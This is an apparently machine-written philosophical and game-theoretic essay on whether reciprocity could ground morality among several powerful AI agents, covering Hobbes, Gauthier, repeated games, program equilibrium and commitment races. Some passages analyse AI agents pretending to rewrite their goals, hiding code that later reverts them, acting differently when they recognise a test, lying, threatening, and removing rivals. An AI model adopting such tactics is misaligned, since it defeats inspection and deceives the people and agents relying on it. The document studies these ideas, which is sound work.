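# Reciprocity as a Basis for Morality Among Several Powerful AI Agents

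## The argument from coexistence and the game theory behind it

Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those that self-interested agents have reason to agree to and keep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians assume that people care mainly about themselves and argue that rationally assessing their own interests will lead them to act morally. This reasoning doesn't obviously depend on the agents being human, and since at least the late 1990s a few writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to AI systems. They suggest that if several very capable AI agents had to live alongside one another, those agents would arrive at something like morality because they would need it.

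The idea centres on reciprocity, which means treating others well only as long as they do the same. The alternative is predation, which means using superior power to take what another agent has, or to remove that agent, instead of bargaining with it.

Most research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) concerns a single system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that aligning each agent with its own owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. So even if every powerful agent does exactly what its owner wants, how the agents would treat one another remains an open question.

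### The argument in six steps

Different writers put the argument differently, but the common core is roughly this:

1. Several capable agents with different goals share a world, and none of them can leave it.
2. Open conflict is costly, usually even for the winner.
3. Each agent understands the others well enough to predict how they will respond to attack or to restraint.
4. No agent knows which of them will be strongest later.
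5. So each agent does best, by the standard of its own goals, under rules of mutual restraint.
6. Such rules are what morality is.

Step 5 is a claim about strategy, so we can test it using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Step 6 is a philosophical claim, and calculating payoffs will not establish it.

The argument depends heavily on agents being uncertain about their future strength. An agent certain of staying the strongest would be constrained by rules that protect the weak and never benefit from them. An agent that might be strongest this year and third the year after has a reason to support such rules, because it may later need their protection. This resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. But Rawls imposed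 the ignorance to make the choice impartial, whereas the AI agents' uncertainty is real, and a good enough forecast of who will win would remove it.

### From Hobbes to AI

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), began from the premise that people are roughly equal in power. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. Without a common power over them, people therefore live in a state of war, where nobody farms or builds because nobody can count on keeping the result. Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline them towards peace, and through reason they can find terms to agree on, which Hobbes called laws of nature. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he summarized them as "Do not that to another, which thou wouldst not have done to thyself".

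Hobbes thought that equality by itself was more likely to bring war than peace, because people who are equally dangerous and distrust one another are safest striking first, and should keep subduing others until no remaining power can threaten them. Steps 1 to 4 above are therefore compatible with pre-emptive war, unless something makes restraint safe. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks an agreement. If the AI agents are the most powerful actors, there is no higher power to punish them, so their rules would have to be self-enforcing.

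Hobbes also had an argument for keeping agreements that relies less on the sovereign. It answers a character he called the Foole, who holds that breaking a promise is reasonable whenever it is to one's advantage, especially when the gain is large enough that the promise-breaker no longer has to fear anyone. Hobbes replied that nobody survives a state of war without allies, and that a known promise-breaker can find allies only among people who misjudge him. He also thought that no one could reasonably expect to succeed in seizing a throne, and that success would teach others to try the same. This reply seems right for an agent that needs allies, but for one with good odds of never needing them again, it depends on those odds, which could change.

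Later philosophers explained the mechanism behind this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), David Hume argued that people keep promises to preserve the trust their future dealings depend on. But he also denied that creatures too weak to make their resentment felt have any claim to justice. In the 1980s and 1990s, David Gauthier and Ken Binmore built whole moral theories on formal game theory.

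Mortensen (1999) made an early version of this argument about AI in a mailing-list post, *Moral behavior of SIs* ("SIs" are superintelligences). Mortensen expected superintelligences to develop norms against killing and stealing for the same reason humans did, and proposed breeding them in simulated evolution to give them built-in cooperative instincts. Mortensen already included the argument's main qualification, which is that humans could expect to share in these norms only if the superintelligences were not overwhelmingly powerful or so different that communication became difficult.

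Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, makes the evolutionary case with foragers. A forager who has had a lucky day has more food than she can use, so she loses little by sharing and may save an unlucky neighbour's life. When her own luck turns, the neighbour returns the favour. Foragers who refuse to share die on their bad days. Vallstrom thinks AIs subject to selection would face the same pressure. The argument depends on strongly diminishing returns, typically logarithmic, so going from 100 units to 1,000 is worth no more than going from 10 to 100. An agent with an insatiable goal, for which each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last, never reaches the point where it loses little by giving something away.

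The fullest recent statement of this argument is a keynote that Beren Millidge gave at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. Millidge contrasts "AI monotheism", where one system outgrows all the others and decides everything by its own values, with "AI polytheism", where many systems compete. A common fear about AI polytheism is that competition would strip out every value except the drive to acquire and reproduce. Millidge replies that competition produced human values in the first place. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not, so evolution and culture favoured affection, anger at cheats, and eventually abstract ideas such as justice and honour. Similar pressures might produce similar values among AIs, but only under certain conditions, of which Millidge lists six.

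| Condition | Why it matters | How AI agents might differ from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any single agent | Gaps in capability may become very large |
| Gains from trade | Agents with fully opposed goals have nothing to offer each other | An agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to trade than two humans do |
| Detection of defection | Agents must be able to catch and punish cheats | AIs may be able to read one another's internal states |
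| Memory and reputation | Bad conduct has a price only if others remember it | AIs may forget much less |
| Communication | Agents need it to make and police agreements | AIs may exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computation | Agents that cannot work out every case fall back on general rules such as "do not steal" | A capable enough agent could calculate each time whether stealing pays |

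Millidge notes in discussing equal power that an agent can be more powerful than any other single agent without being more powerful than all of them together. A coalition of the others can still have some leverage over such an agent.

The table lists Millidge's conditions for human-like values, which are a narrower target than cooperation. Perfect monitoring would make cooperation easier, but it would also make much of human morality unnecessary, since much of it exists to deter cheats. Unlimited computation would not necessarily end cooperation. Millidge imagines agents who endlessly calculate the best moment to defect and perhaps find that it never comes. They would cooperate without having values in the sense that moral philosophers mean. A commenter on the published transcript went further and doubted that relying on habits makes much difference, because people drop habits almost as soon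 as those habits stop being useful. On that view, an ally who cooperates out of habit is only slightly slower to betray you than one who recalculates each time.

### Three things "ground" could mean

That exchange is partly about what it would take for reciprocity to "ground" morality, and "ground" can mean at least three things. Suppose two AI agents each leave the other's data centres alone.

Perhaps the two agents don't grab things because developers scrapped the models that did, or because agents that grabbed things lost out to alliances of agents that didn't. Vallstrom and Millidge mostly offer this kind of explanation, which can be true even if neither agent has ever thought about the matter.

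We might instead ask whether each agent has a reason to hold back, given what it wants. It does if it would lose more from retaliation than it would gain by taking a data centre. Since Plato, philosophers have tried to show that acting morally is in one's own interest, or at least compatible with it. Gregory Kavka named this effort the Reconciliation Project, and it includes Hobbes's reply to the Foole. Explaining a habit does not settle whether the habit is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about evolutionary models of fair division, whose agents cannot revise their strategies.

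We might instead ask what makes seizing the data centre wrong, if it is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, some social contract theorists make the bolder claim that the fact that everyone would agree to a rule, each for their own reasons, itself justifies the rule.

People can have a self-interested reason to follow a practice that isn't right. Honour killings, for example, may deter slights by showing that a group is willing to take revenge, especially where the state is weak. That would help to explain the practice, and might even give members of the group a self-interested reason to continue it, but almost nobody concludes that it makes the killings right. Similarly, steps 1 to 5 of the argument, if they work, give agents a reason for restraint, but only step 6 addresses whether restraint is right.

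### The prisoner's dilemma

Whether the agents have that reason depends on the structure of their situation. The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents, A and B, each choose at the same time whether to cooperate (leave the other's resources alone) or defect (seize some of them). The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
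| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Understanding each other perfectly does not help the agents, because each then knows that the other will defect.

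Outside enforcement would solve this problem. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for the social behaviour of language-model agents, includes a version of the game with these same four numbers in which both sides first post a deposit of 2. If only one side breaks the agreement, it forfeits its deposit to the other. The cheat then ends up with 5 − 2 = 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, and the victim gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is never the worse choice. But someone has to hold the deposits, and that role is a small version of Hobbes's sovereign.

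The other way out is to play more than once. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 saying how much next period's payoff counts now. A patient agent has δ near 1. Suppose that both agents follow the harshest simple rule available: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects today gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

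5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what the defector gains today, and the bottom is the difference between the payoffs for successful cheating and mutual defection. With δ = 0.9, loyal cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, so the agent cooperates. With δ = 0.3, the figures are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the agent defects.

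The patience threshold rises the longer the victim takes to notice the theft, which illustrates Millidge's condition about detection. If the victim takes two rounds, the thief collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the required patience rises to about 0.71. If the victim takes five rounds, it rises to about 0.87.

Gentler punishments also demand more patience. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated game, and the winner was tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did last. When both agents use it with these payoffs, cooperation holds only if δ is at least 2/3, because a defector can win its way back into favour by accepting a single bad round. (Millidge's talk has the strategy open with defection. Two copies of plain tit-for-tat that began that way would never cooperate at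 all.)

### The folk theorem and its two catches

This example illustrates a general result called the folk theorem. Patient agents who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than it can secure alone. In the game above, an agent can secure 1 by always defecting, so patient agents can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both get more than 1.

The main worry about the theorem is whether the threats behind it are believable, since punishing someone can also hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) addressed this in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In their two-player proof, if either player departs from the agreed pattern, each holds the other to the lowest payoff it can force for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the pattern. A player who shirks the punishing faces punishment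 in turn. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition so that the group can reward those who carried out the punishment.

This is good news for step 5 of the argument, but it comes with two catches.

One problem is that the theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. With the same payoffs, suppose that A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B still cooperates. Any departure by either agent leads to mutual defection forever. A averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5, which is more than the 1 B would get from mutual defection. For δ above about 0.84, neither agent gains by departing, so this arrangement is an equilibrium even though B is in effect paying tribute to A. Nothing in the payoffs marks A as the stronger party, and A takes the tribute only because both agents expect it to.

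So the theorem shows that mutual restraint is possible, but not that agents will choose it. Economists know this, but according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they sometimes implicitly assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. Step 5 of the coexistence argument relies on the same assumption, and there it needs some defence.

The evidence that bargaining leads to fair terms is mixed. Brian Skyrms modelled a population whose members meet in pairs and each claim a third, a half or two thirds of some good. Both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole, and successful strategies spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reran the model from 200 random starting points, and most populations ended up with everyone claiming half. When members were modestly more likely to meet others with the same strategy, all of the populations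 did. This is encouraging, but the claimants in the model are equally strong. Results from bargaining theory are less encouraging for unequal parties. In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite analysed two men, Luke and Matthew, competing for a limited resource, where failure to agree was the worst possible result for Luke but not for Matthew. The three formulas that philosophers most often use to divide the gains all favour Matthew. The bargain depends partly on what each side would get if bargaining failed, called its disagreement point, so a stable agreement between unequal agents will tend to reflect their inequality.

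The theorem also assumes that the same players remain forever. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before then can't affect what happens in the last one, so nobody cooperates there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin noted that real economic agents often have finite lives. They also proved that in a long but finite game, a small chance that the other player is not perfectly rational restores roughly the full range of outcomes. Millidge expects AIs to suffer less from this problem than humans do, since they have no natural lifespan and so no obvious final round.

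Even an agent with no natural lifespan may not survive, however. The δ in the formula has to cover both how much an agent cares about the future and how likely the relationship is to continue. If an agent values the next period at 0.95 of this one but sees only a 50% chance that both parties will still be there, its effective δ is 0.475, just under the threshold. One agent may also be able to change that chance by permanently removing its rival, which would remove the threat of retaliation that made cooperation worthwhile.

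## Two agents that can read each other's decision rules

Suppose two AI agents deal with each other only once. Neither can retaliate later, so they lose the threat that made cooperation worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The coexistence argument is then left mostly with its third step, the claim that the agents understand each other. Mutual understanding does not help in an ordinary one-off dilemma, but it might if each agent could read the other's decision rule before acting, and if its own rule could make its choice depend on what it read.

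### The Foole without a future

Hobbes's Foole asks why anyone should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them. Much of Hobbes's reply relies on a known promise-breaker's later need for allies, so that part doesn't apply to agents who meet only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume's example of two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the first farmer will have no reason to help once his own harvest is in. His neighbour knows this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests.

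In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) answered the Foole by distinguishing two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best serves its goals at the time. A constrained maximizer gives up the extra gain from defecting when a fair arrangement would benefit both sides and it expects the other agent to cooperate too. It still defects against a straightforward maximizer.

The earlier payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for exploiting a cooperator, who gets 0. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximizers get 3 each. A straightforward maximizer gets only 1 whoever it meets, because the constrained ones see what it is and defect. So an entirely selfish agent that could choose its disposition would choose to be constrained. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes the argument as having two steps: it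 is rational to acquire the disposition because of the deals it makes possible, and it is then rational to act on it.

Many critics think the second step fails. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Chiotis discusses in the thesis *Morals by Convention*, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who forms the intention to drink a toxin that will make them ill for a day. Forming the intention is clearly worthwhile, but once you have the money, there seems to be no reason to drink. Holly Smith similarly objected that being disposed to cooperate does not guarantee cooperating, and that the most profitable course is to have the disposition and then not follow it. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) adds that Gauthier never specified how agents could adopt the disposition.

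I these objections have a weak point, it is that they assume an agent who can reconsider.

A program does what its code specifies, so it cannot later be tempted to deviate unless someone rewrites it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as moves by a player. Gauthier's theory may therefore suit AI agents better than the humans he wrote it for, as long as the agents cannot secretly change their decision rules after others have read them.

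### Agents that are only partly readable

Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions only some of the time. He worked out how good this detection has to be.

Measure payoffs on a scale where exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. Let n be the payoff when nobody cooperates and c the payoff when both do. Then define three more quantities:

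- r is the share of the population that is constrained.
- p is the chance that two constrained agents recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained agent misreads a straightforward one, which reads it correctly and exploits it.

Every agent starts from n. A constrained agent gains c − n when it meets another constrained agent and they recognize each other, and loses n when a straightforward agent exploits it. On average it gets

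n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A straightforward agent gains 1 − n whenever it exploits a constrained one, so on average it gets

n + rq(1 − n).

The constrained agent does better when

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(c − n)].

If n = 1/3, c = 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is 1, so p/q must be greater than 3. That is, constrained agents must recognize one another more than three times as often as straightforward agents exploit them. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.15, constrained agents average about 0.41 and straightforward ones 0.38. If q rises to 0.25, straightforward agents do better, averaging 0.42 while constrained agents average 0.39.

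The required ratio also depends on what share of the population is constrained. With the same payoffs, it is about 2.1 when 90% of agents are constrained and 11 when only 10% are. This is a problem for the coexistence argument because the first few constrained agents have few partners and many potential exploiters, so they need to be very good at telling the two apart.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord doubted that people are readable enough for any of this to apply. AI agents might be, if they can inspect one another's code or internal states. But better deception can offset better inspection. Because the ratio of p to q is what matters, an advance that doubled both would not change the agents' situation.

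### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied the case where both decision rules are fully readable. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects on the player's behalf. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

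The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. So cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single meeting, without patience or a reputation. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

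In program equilibrium, each program reads the other, so submitting a different program can change what the other one does. The case for cooperating therefore doesn't depend on a more controversial argument, that you should cooperate with an exact copy of yourself because the copy will do whatever you do. Critics of that argument reply that your choice does not cause the copy's choice, so you would still gain by defecting, and philosophers remain divided.

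But requiring an identical program is very fragile. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect. Two AI agents from different developers would fail the test no matter how cooperative they were.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test for identical code with a test of behaviour. Its programs search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. They cooperate if they find one and otherwise defect. The outcome is not obvious when such a program meets its own copy, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This seems to lead to an endless regress and then to defection.

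The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs therefore find a proof of S and cooperate.

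Real programs cannot search forever, but Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed that the result still holds for programs that only look for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. They also studied a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of what happens when the strict program meets the trusting one. The table combines these results with the payoffs used above, and each entry is the payoff to the program in that row.

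| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Strict: defects unless it proves cooperation | Trusting: cooperates unless it proves defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Trusting | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The strict program exploits the trusting one. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The strict program cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so no opponent can exploit it. It therefore defects while the trusting program cooperates.

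Two trusting programs also do badly, defecting against each other by the same reasoning that leads two strict programs to cooperate. If a proof existed that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Two agents can therefore fail to cooperate even when each gives the other the benefit of the doubt.

The strict program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but its designer could score higher by exploiting it. Bárász and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this check, so PrudentBot exploits it and gets 5 instead of 3. Peter Danielson, who also wrote programs to play the dilemma, favoured a similar rule over Gauthier's: cooperate only if the other agent's cooperation depends on yours. Gauthier's own argument, that an agent should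 adopt whichever disposition has the best payoff, seems to support Danielson's rule. If so, agents that can read each other will cooperate with those that would punish them for defecting and exploit the rest.

### Simulation and partial information

Searching for proofs is usually impractical, so some researchers have studied programs that simulate their opponents instead. But if each program simulates the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2019) solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average, always in cooperation. A program that always defects against this program gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2. It would have gotten 3 by cooperating.

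Such a program responds identically to any two opponents that behave the same way, so comments in their code don't matter. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also shows that simulating programs can cooperate with proof-based ones, which is encouraging for agents whose developers never coordinated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) extended the approach to games with more than two players and to a much wider range of outcomes. They found that simulating programs can sustain the full range only if they share a source of randomness, such as a coin toss they can all see.

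An agent may also be able to read a program without knowing what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent. The strict program is not that opponent, so the other program will cooperate with it. But to prove this, the strict program must prove that the other program's search will fail, and that proof may be longer than the search. Whether the strict program finds the proof in time, and so whether the two cooperate, depends on an open problem about the lengths of proofs.

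The same authors simulated populations of eight different programs in which the more successful ones spread. With full transparency, every population ended up fully cooperative, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. They then limited each program's information about its opponent, measuring transparency from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated at 0.48. Programs that required only 50% confidence cooperated from 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

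The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs. AI agents built on large neural networks are far harder to analyse, though researchers have begun to test language models that see each other's programs. Still, the general pattern agrees with Gauthier's inequality in that agents can cooperate without reading each other perfectly.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if each agent can change what it does without changing what the other sees, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This holds however much else the agents can see. For example, an agent that has watched another behave well in a thousand tests learns very little if the other can recognize a test and behaves differently outside one.

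### Lopsided deals and races to commit

Transparency makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily on fair terms. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for programs that can read each other, so very unequal outcomes can be equilibria here, as they can in repeated games.

In the repeated game, A could force B to accept an average of 1.5 a round while A got 4, but only if both agents were patient. If the agents can read each other's programs, A can get the same terms in a single meeting. Suppose both programs see the same coin toss. On heads both cooperate, and on tails A defects while B cooperates. Each program defects if the other is not the agreed counterpart. A's expected payoff is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and B's is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If B's owner submits a program that defects on tails, A's program reads this and defects whatever the toss, leaving B with at most 1, so B's owner accepts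 the original terms.

B's owner might accept those terms, rather than hold out for better ones, because A committed first. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. (An AGI is an artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a formal description of what an agent wants.) If one visibly changes its goals so that getting less than $80 would be terrible for it, the other will probably take the remaining $20. If both change their goals this way, they get nothing.

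We can extend this example to see how much the contest might cost the agents. Suppose each agent either commits to demanding $80 or stays flexible, two flexible agents split the money equally, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. In one equilibrium, each agent commits 60% of the time. Both therefore commit 36% of the time, in which case they get nothing, and each averages $32 overall. If neither could commit, each would get $50.

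If one agent can see the other's commitment before making its own, the two still reach a deal, but the agent that looked gets $20. Being good at understanding others is therefore a disadvantage in this situation. Each agent has a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before it knows much about the other, and even to avoid finding out what the other has committed to.

Threats work in much the same way. Suppose A can destroy something worth 10 to B, would lose 2 by doing so, and demands 6 to leave it alone. Without a commitment from A, B has no reason to believe the threat, because A would lose 2 by carrying it out and gain nothing. If A's code visibly commits it to carrying out the threat unless B pays, B does better to pay. But if B has already committed never to pay, and A can see this, A has nothing to gain from making the threat. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, A loses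 2 and B loses 10.

Even sensible agents may struggle to all commit to refusing blackmail and accepting fair offers, because both are hard to define. Miller and colleagues ask how blackmail differs from holding out for $80, or from a barista refusing to hand over a latte without payment. Agents can also disagree in good faith about what is fair. If one commits to accepting no less than $50 and the other, believing it contributed more, commits to accepting no less than $60, they cannot reach a deal.

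Gauthier excluded coercion from the bargaining that sets his moral rules. Chiotis discusses one possible defence, that coerced agreements are unstable because the victims realize they could have done better. But anyone could have done better with a stronger starting position. If coercion in particular makes people want to renegotiate, it is presumably because they think it was unfair, which is already a moral judgement. Agents concerned only with their own goals would need some other reason not to threaten each other.

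### When agents would rather not be readable

Gauthier's two dispositions succeed or fail in a dilemma where cooperation benefits everyone, but many situations aren't like this. In an example from *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier's Tanner Lecture on Human Values, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, while Brian wants to go only if Jane does. With the payoffs Gauthier assigned, on a scale from 0 to 1, their best strategies are to randomize. Jane goes with probability 2/7 and has an expected payoff of 0.4. If Brian could see her actual decision before making his own, he would go when she went and stay home when she stayed home, and the best she could get would be 0.25. So Jane has a good reason to hide her decision, and Brian has similar reasons to hide his.

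Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce when its castle is strong, so if it stays silent, the attacker will infer that the castle is weak and destroy it. This happens half the time. If the attacker knows the AI might lie, it can't learn the castle's strength from what the AI says, so it only raids the fields. If a raid counts as a loss of 10 and the castle's destruction as a loss of 100, the honest AI loses 50 on average and the potential liar loses 10.

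An agent might therefore want others to be able to verify its promises without learning its weaknesses. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their goals, though both sides would still need to trust that program.

### Rewriting one's own goals

An AI might be able to decide what to want, which people mostly cannot do, and Miller and colleagues argue that it would sometimes have a reason to. This is surprising because an agent normally protects its goals. An AI that wants paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is usually to keep wanting paperclips.

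The exception is when other agents can at least partly see an agent's goals and will treat it better if it changes them. Suppose that A makes paperclips and B makes thumbtacks, and that the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are thousands of paperclips for A and thousands of thumbtacks for B. Both rewrite their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, so each now values an outcome at the average of the two payoffs. If B cooperates, A gets (3 + 3)/2 = 3 by cooperating and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A now prefers to cooperate whatever B does, and so does B. They make 3,000 paperclips and 3,000 thumbtacks, where the original agents would have made 1,000 of each, so the change served each agent's old goal.

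A constrained maximizer still wants only paperclips and holds back under certain conditions. The rewritten agent actually wants its partner to succeed, so the Foole's question no longer arises for it. But it is also an unconditional cooperator in this game. If B only pretended to change, B defects and makes 5,000 thumbtacks, while A makes no paperclips at all. (Ao and Wu have modelled AI that cannot defect.)

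Miller and colleagues acknowledge that each agent does best by pretending to change its goals, if it can get away with it. An AI might also change its goals sincerely but first hide a piece of code that will later change them back. The changed AI would pass any inspection of its current goals and might not know about the hidden code. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to put considerable effort into making changes that others can verify, and into searching themselves for anything a past version left behind. These precautions use a lot of resources, and the doubt that remains makes the change less valuable.

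An AI's ability to rewrite its goals can also weaken other sources of trust. A reputation for honesty is worth protecting partly because it is hard to rebuild. An AI that could cheat someone and then visibly rewrite itself to be honest would lose less by cheating, so others would put less weight on its reputation. Once everyone knows such a rewrite is possible, an AI that declines to make it also looks suspicious.

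One change of goals can also lead to another. Suppose the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker, now valuing both products equally, meet a more hostile AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their current standards, a huge increase in thumbtacks might be worth giving up all paperclips, so they agree. The original paperclip maker now opposes paperclips, after two changes that each seemed reasonable when it made them. It could have protected itself by building in a rule against any later change that it would have rejected under its original goal. But if that rule also made it easier to drop its concern for thumbtacks, its partner would have had less reason to trust it.

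Miller and colleagues support this with stories and simple examples rather than a formal model, so it is hard to know how often an AI would find such a change to its goals worthwhile. They are clearer that an AI has a reason to become a better partner only while it cares how other agents treat it, and that an AI that quickly became by far the most powerful would probably leave its goals unchanged.

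## Two rivals whose power keeps changing hands

The coexistence argument depends on agents not knowing who will be strongest later, so it is most convincing when two rivals repeatedly overtake each other. Suppose two AI agents share a computing cluster, and whichever is currently stronger decides how to divide its capacity. Events that neither agent controls, such as upgrades and hardware failures, keep changing which one is stronger. The weaker agent always survives, so it may be the stronger one next month.

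Economists have studied the same problem with political parties. Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul set out the standard model in *A Theory of Political Compromise* (1998), later published as *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000). In every period, forever, the party in power divides a pie of fixed size between itself and its rival however it likes. Power then shifts at random, with odds that depend on each party's current strength. Nobody enforces agreements, so the party in power shares only if it expects to lose more later by being greedy than it would gain now.

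### Restraint as insurance

A simplified version shows how this can work. The pie has size 1, and each agent values a share x at √x, which gives it diminishing returns. Half the pie is worth about 0.71 and the whole pie is worth 1, so the second half adds only 0.29. A fair coin toss determines who holds power each period. The agents share equally until one of them, while in power, takes more than half. After that, whoever holds power takes everything.

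An agent that keeps sharing gets √0.5 ≈ 0.707 every period, or 0.707/(1 − δ) in total. A holder that breaks the agreement gets 1 today. After that it gets 1 when it holds power and 0 when it doesn't, which averages 0.5. So it shares if

0.707/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 0.707 ≥ 1 − 0.5δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.586. At δ = 0.9, sharing is worth 7.07 and breaking the agreement is worth 5.5.

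The agreement is a kind of insurance. Each agent gives up half the pie when it is strong and receives half when it is weak. An agent like this would accept as little as a guaranteed quarter of the pie, since that is worth √0.25 = 0.5 to it, the same as a coin toss for the whole pie.

Power usually lasts longer than a coin toss would suggest. Let ρ be the chance that the current holder keeps power in the next period. Breaking the agreement is then worth

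½ [1/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ(2ρ − 1))].

The first term in the brackets is the two agents' combined payoff after the breach, and the second is the advantage of being in power when it happens. At δ = 0.9, the expression comes to 6.79 if ρ is 90% and 7.63 if ρ is 95%. Sharing is still worth 7.07, so equal sharing holds as long as ρ is at most about 92%. Power is quite stable at that level, since an agent with a 92% chance of keeping it each period stays in power for more than 12 periods on average.

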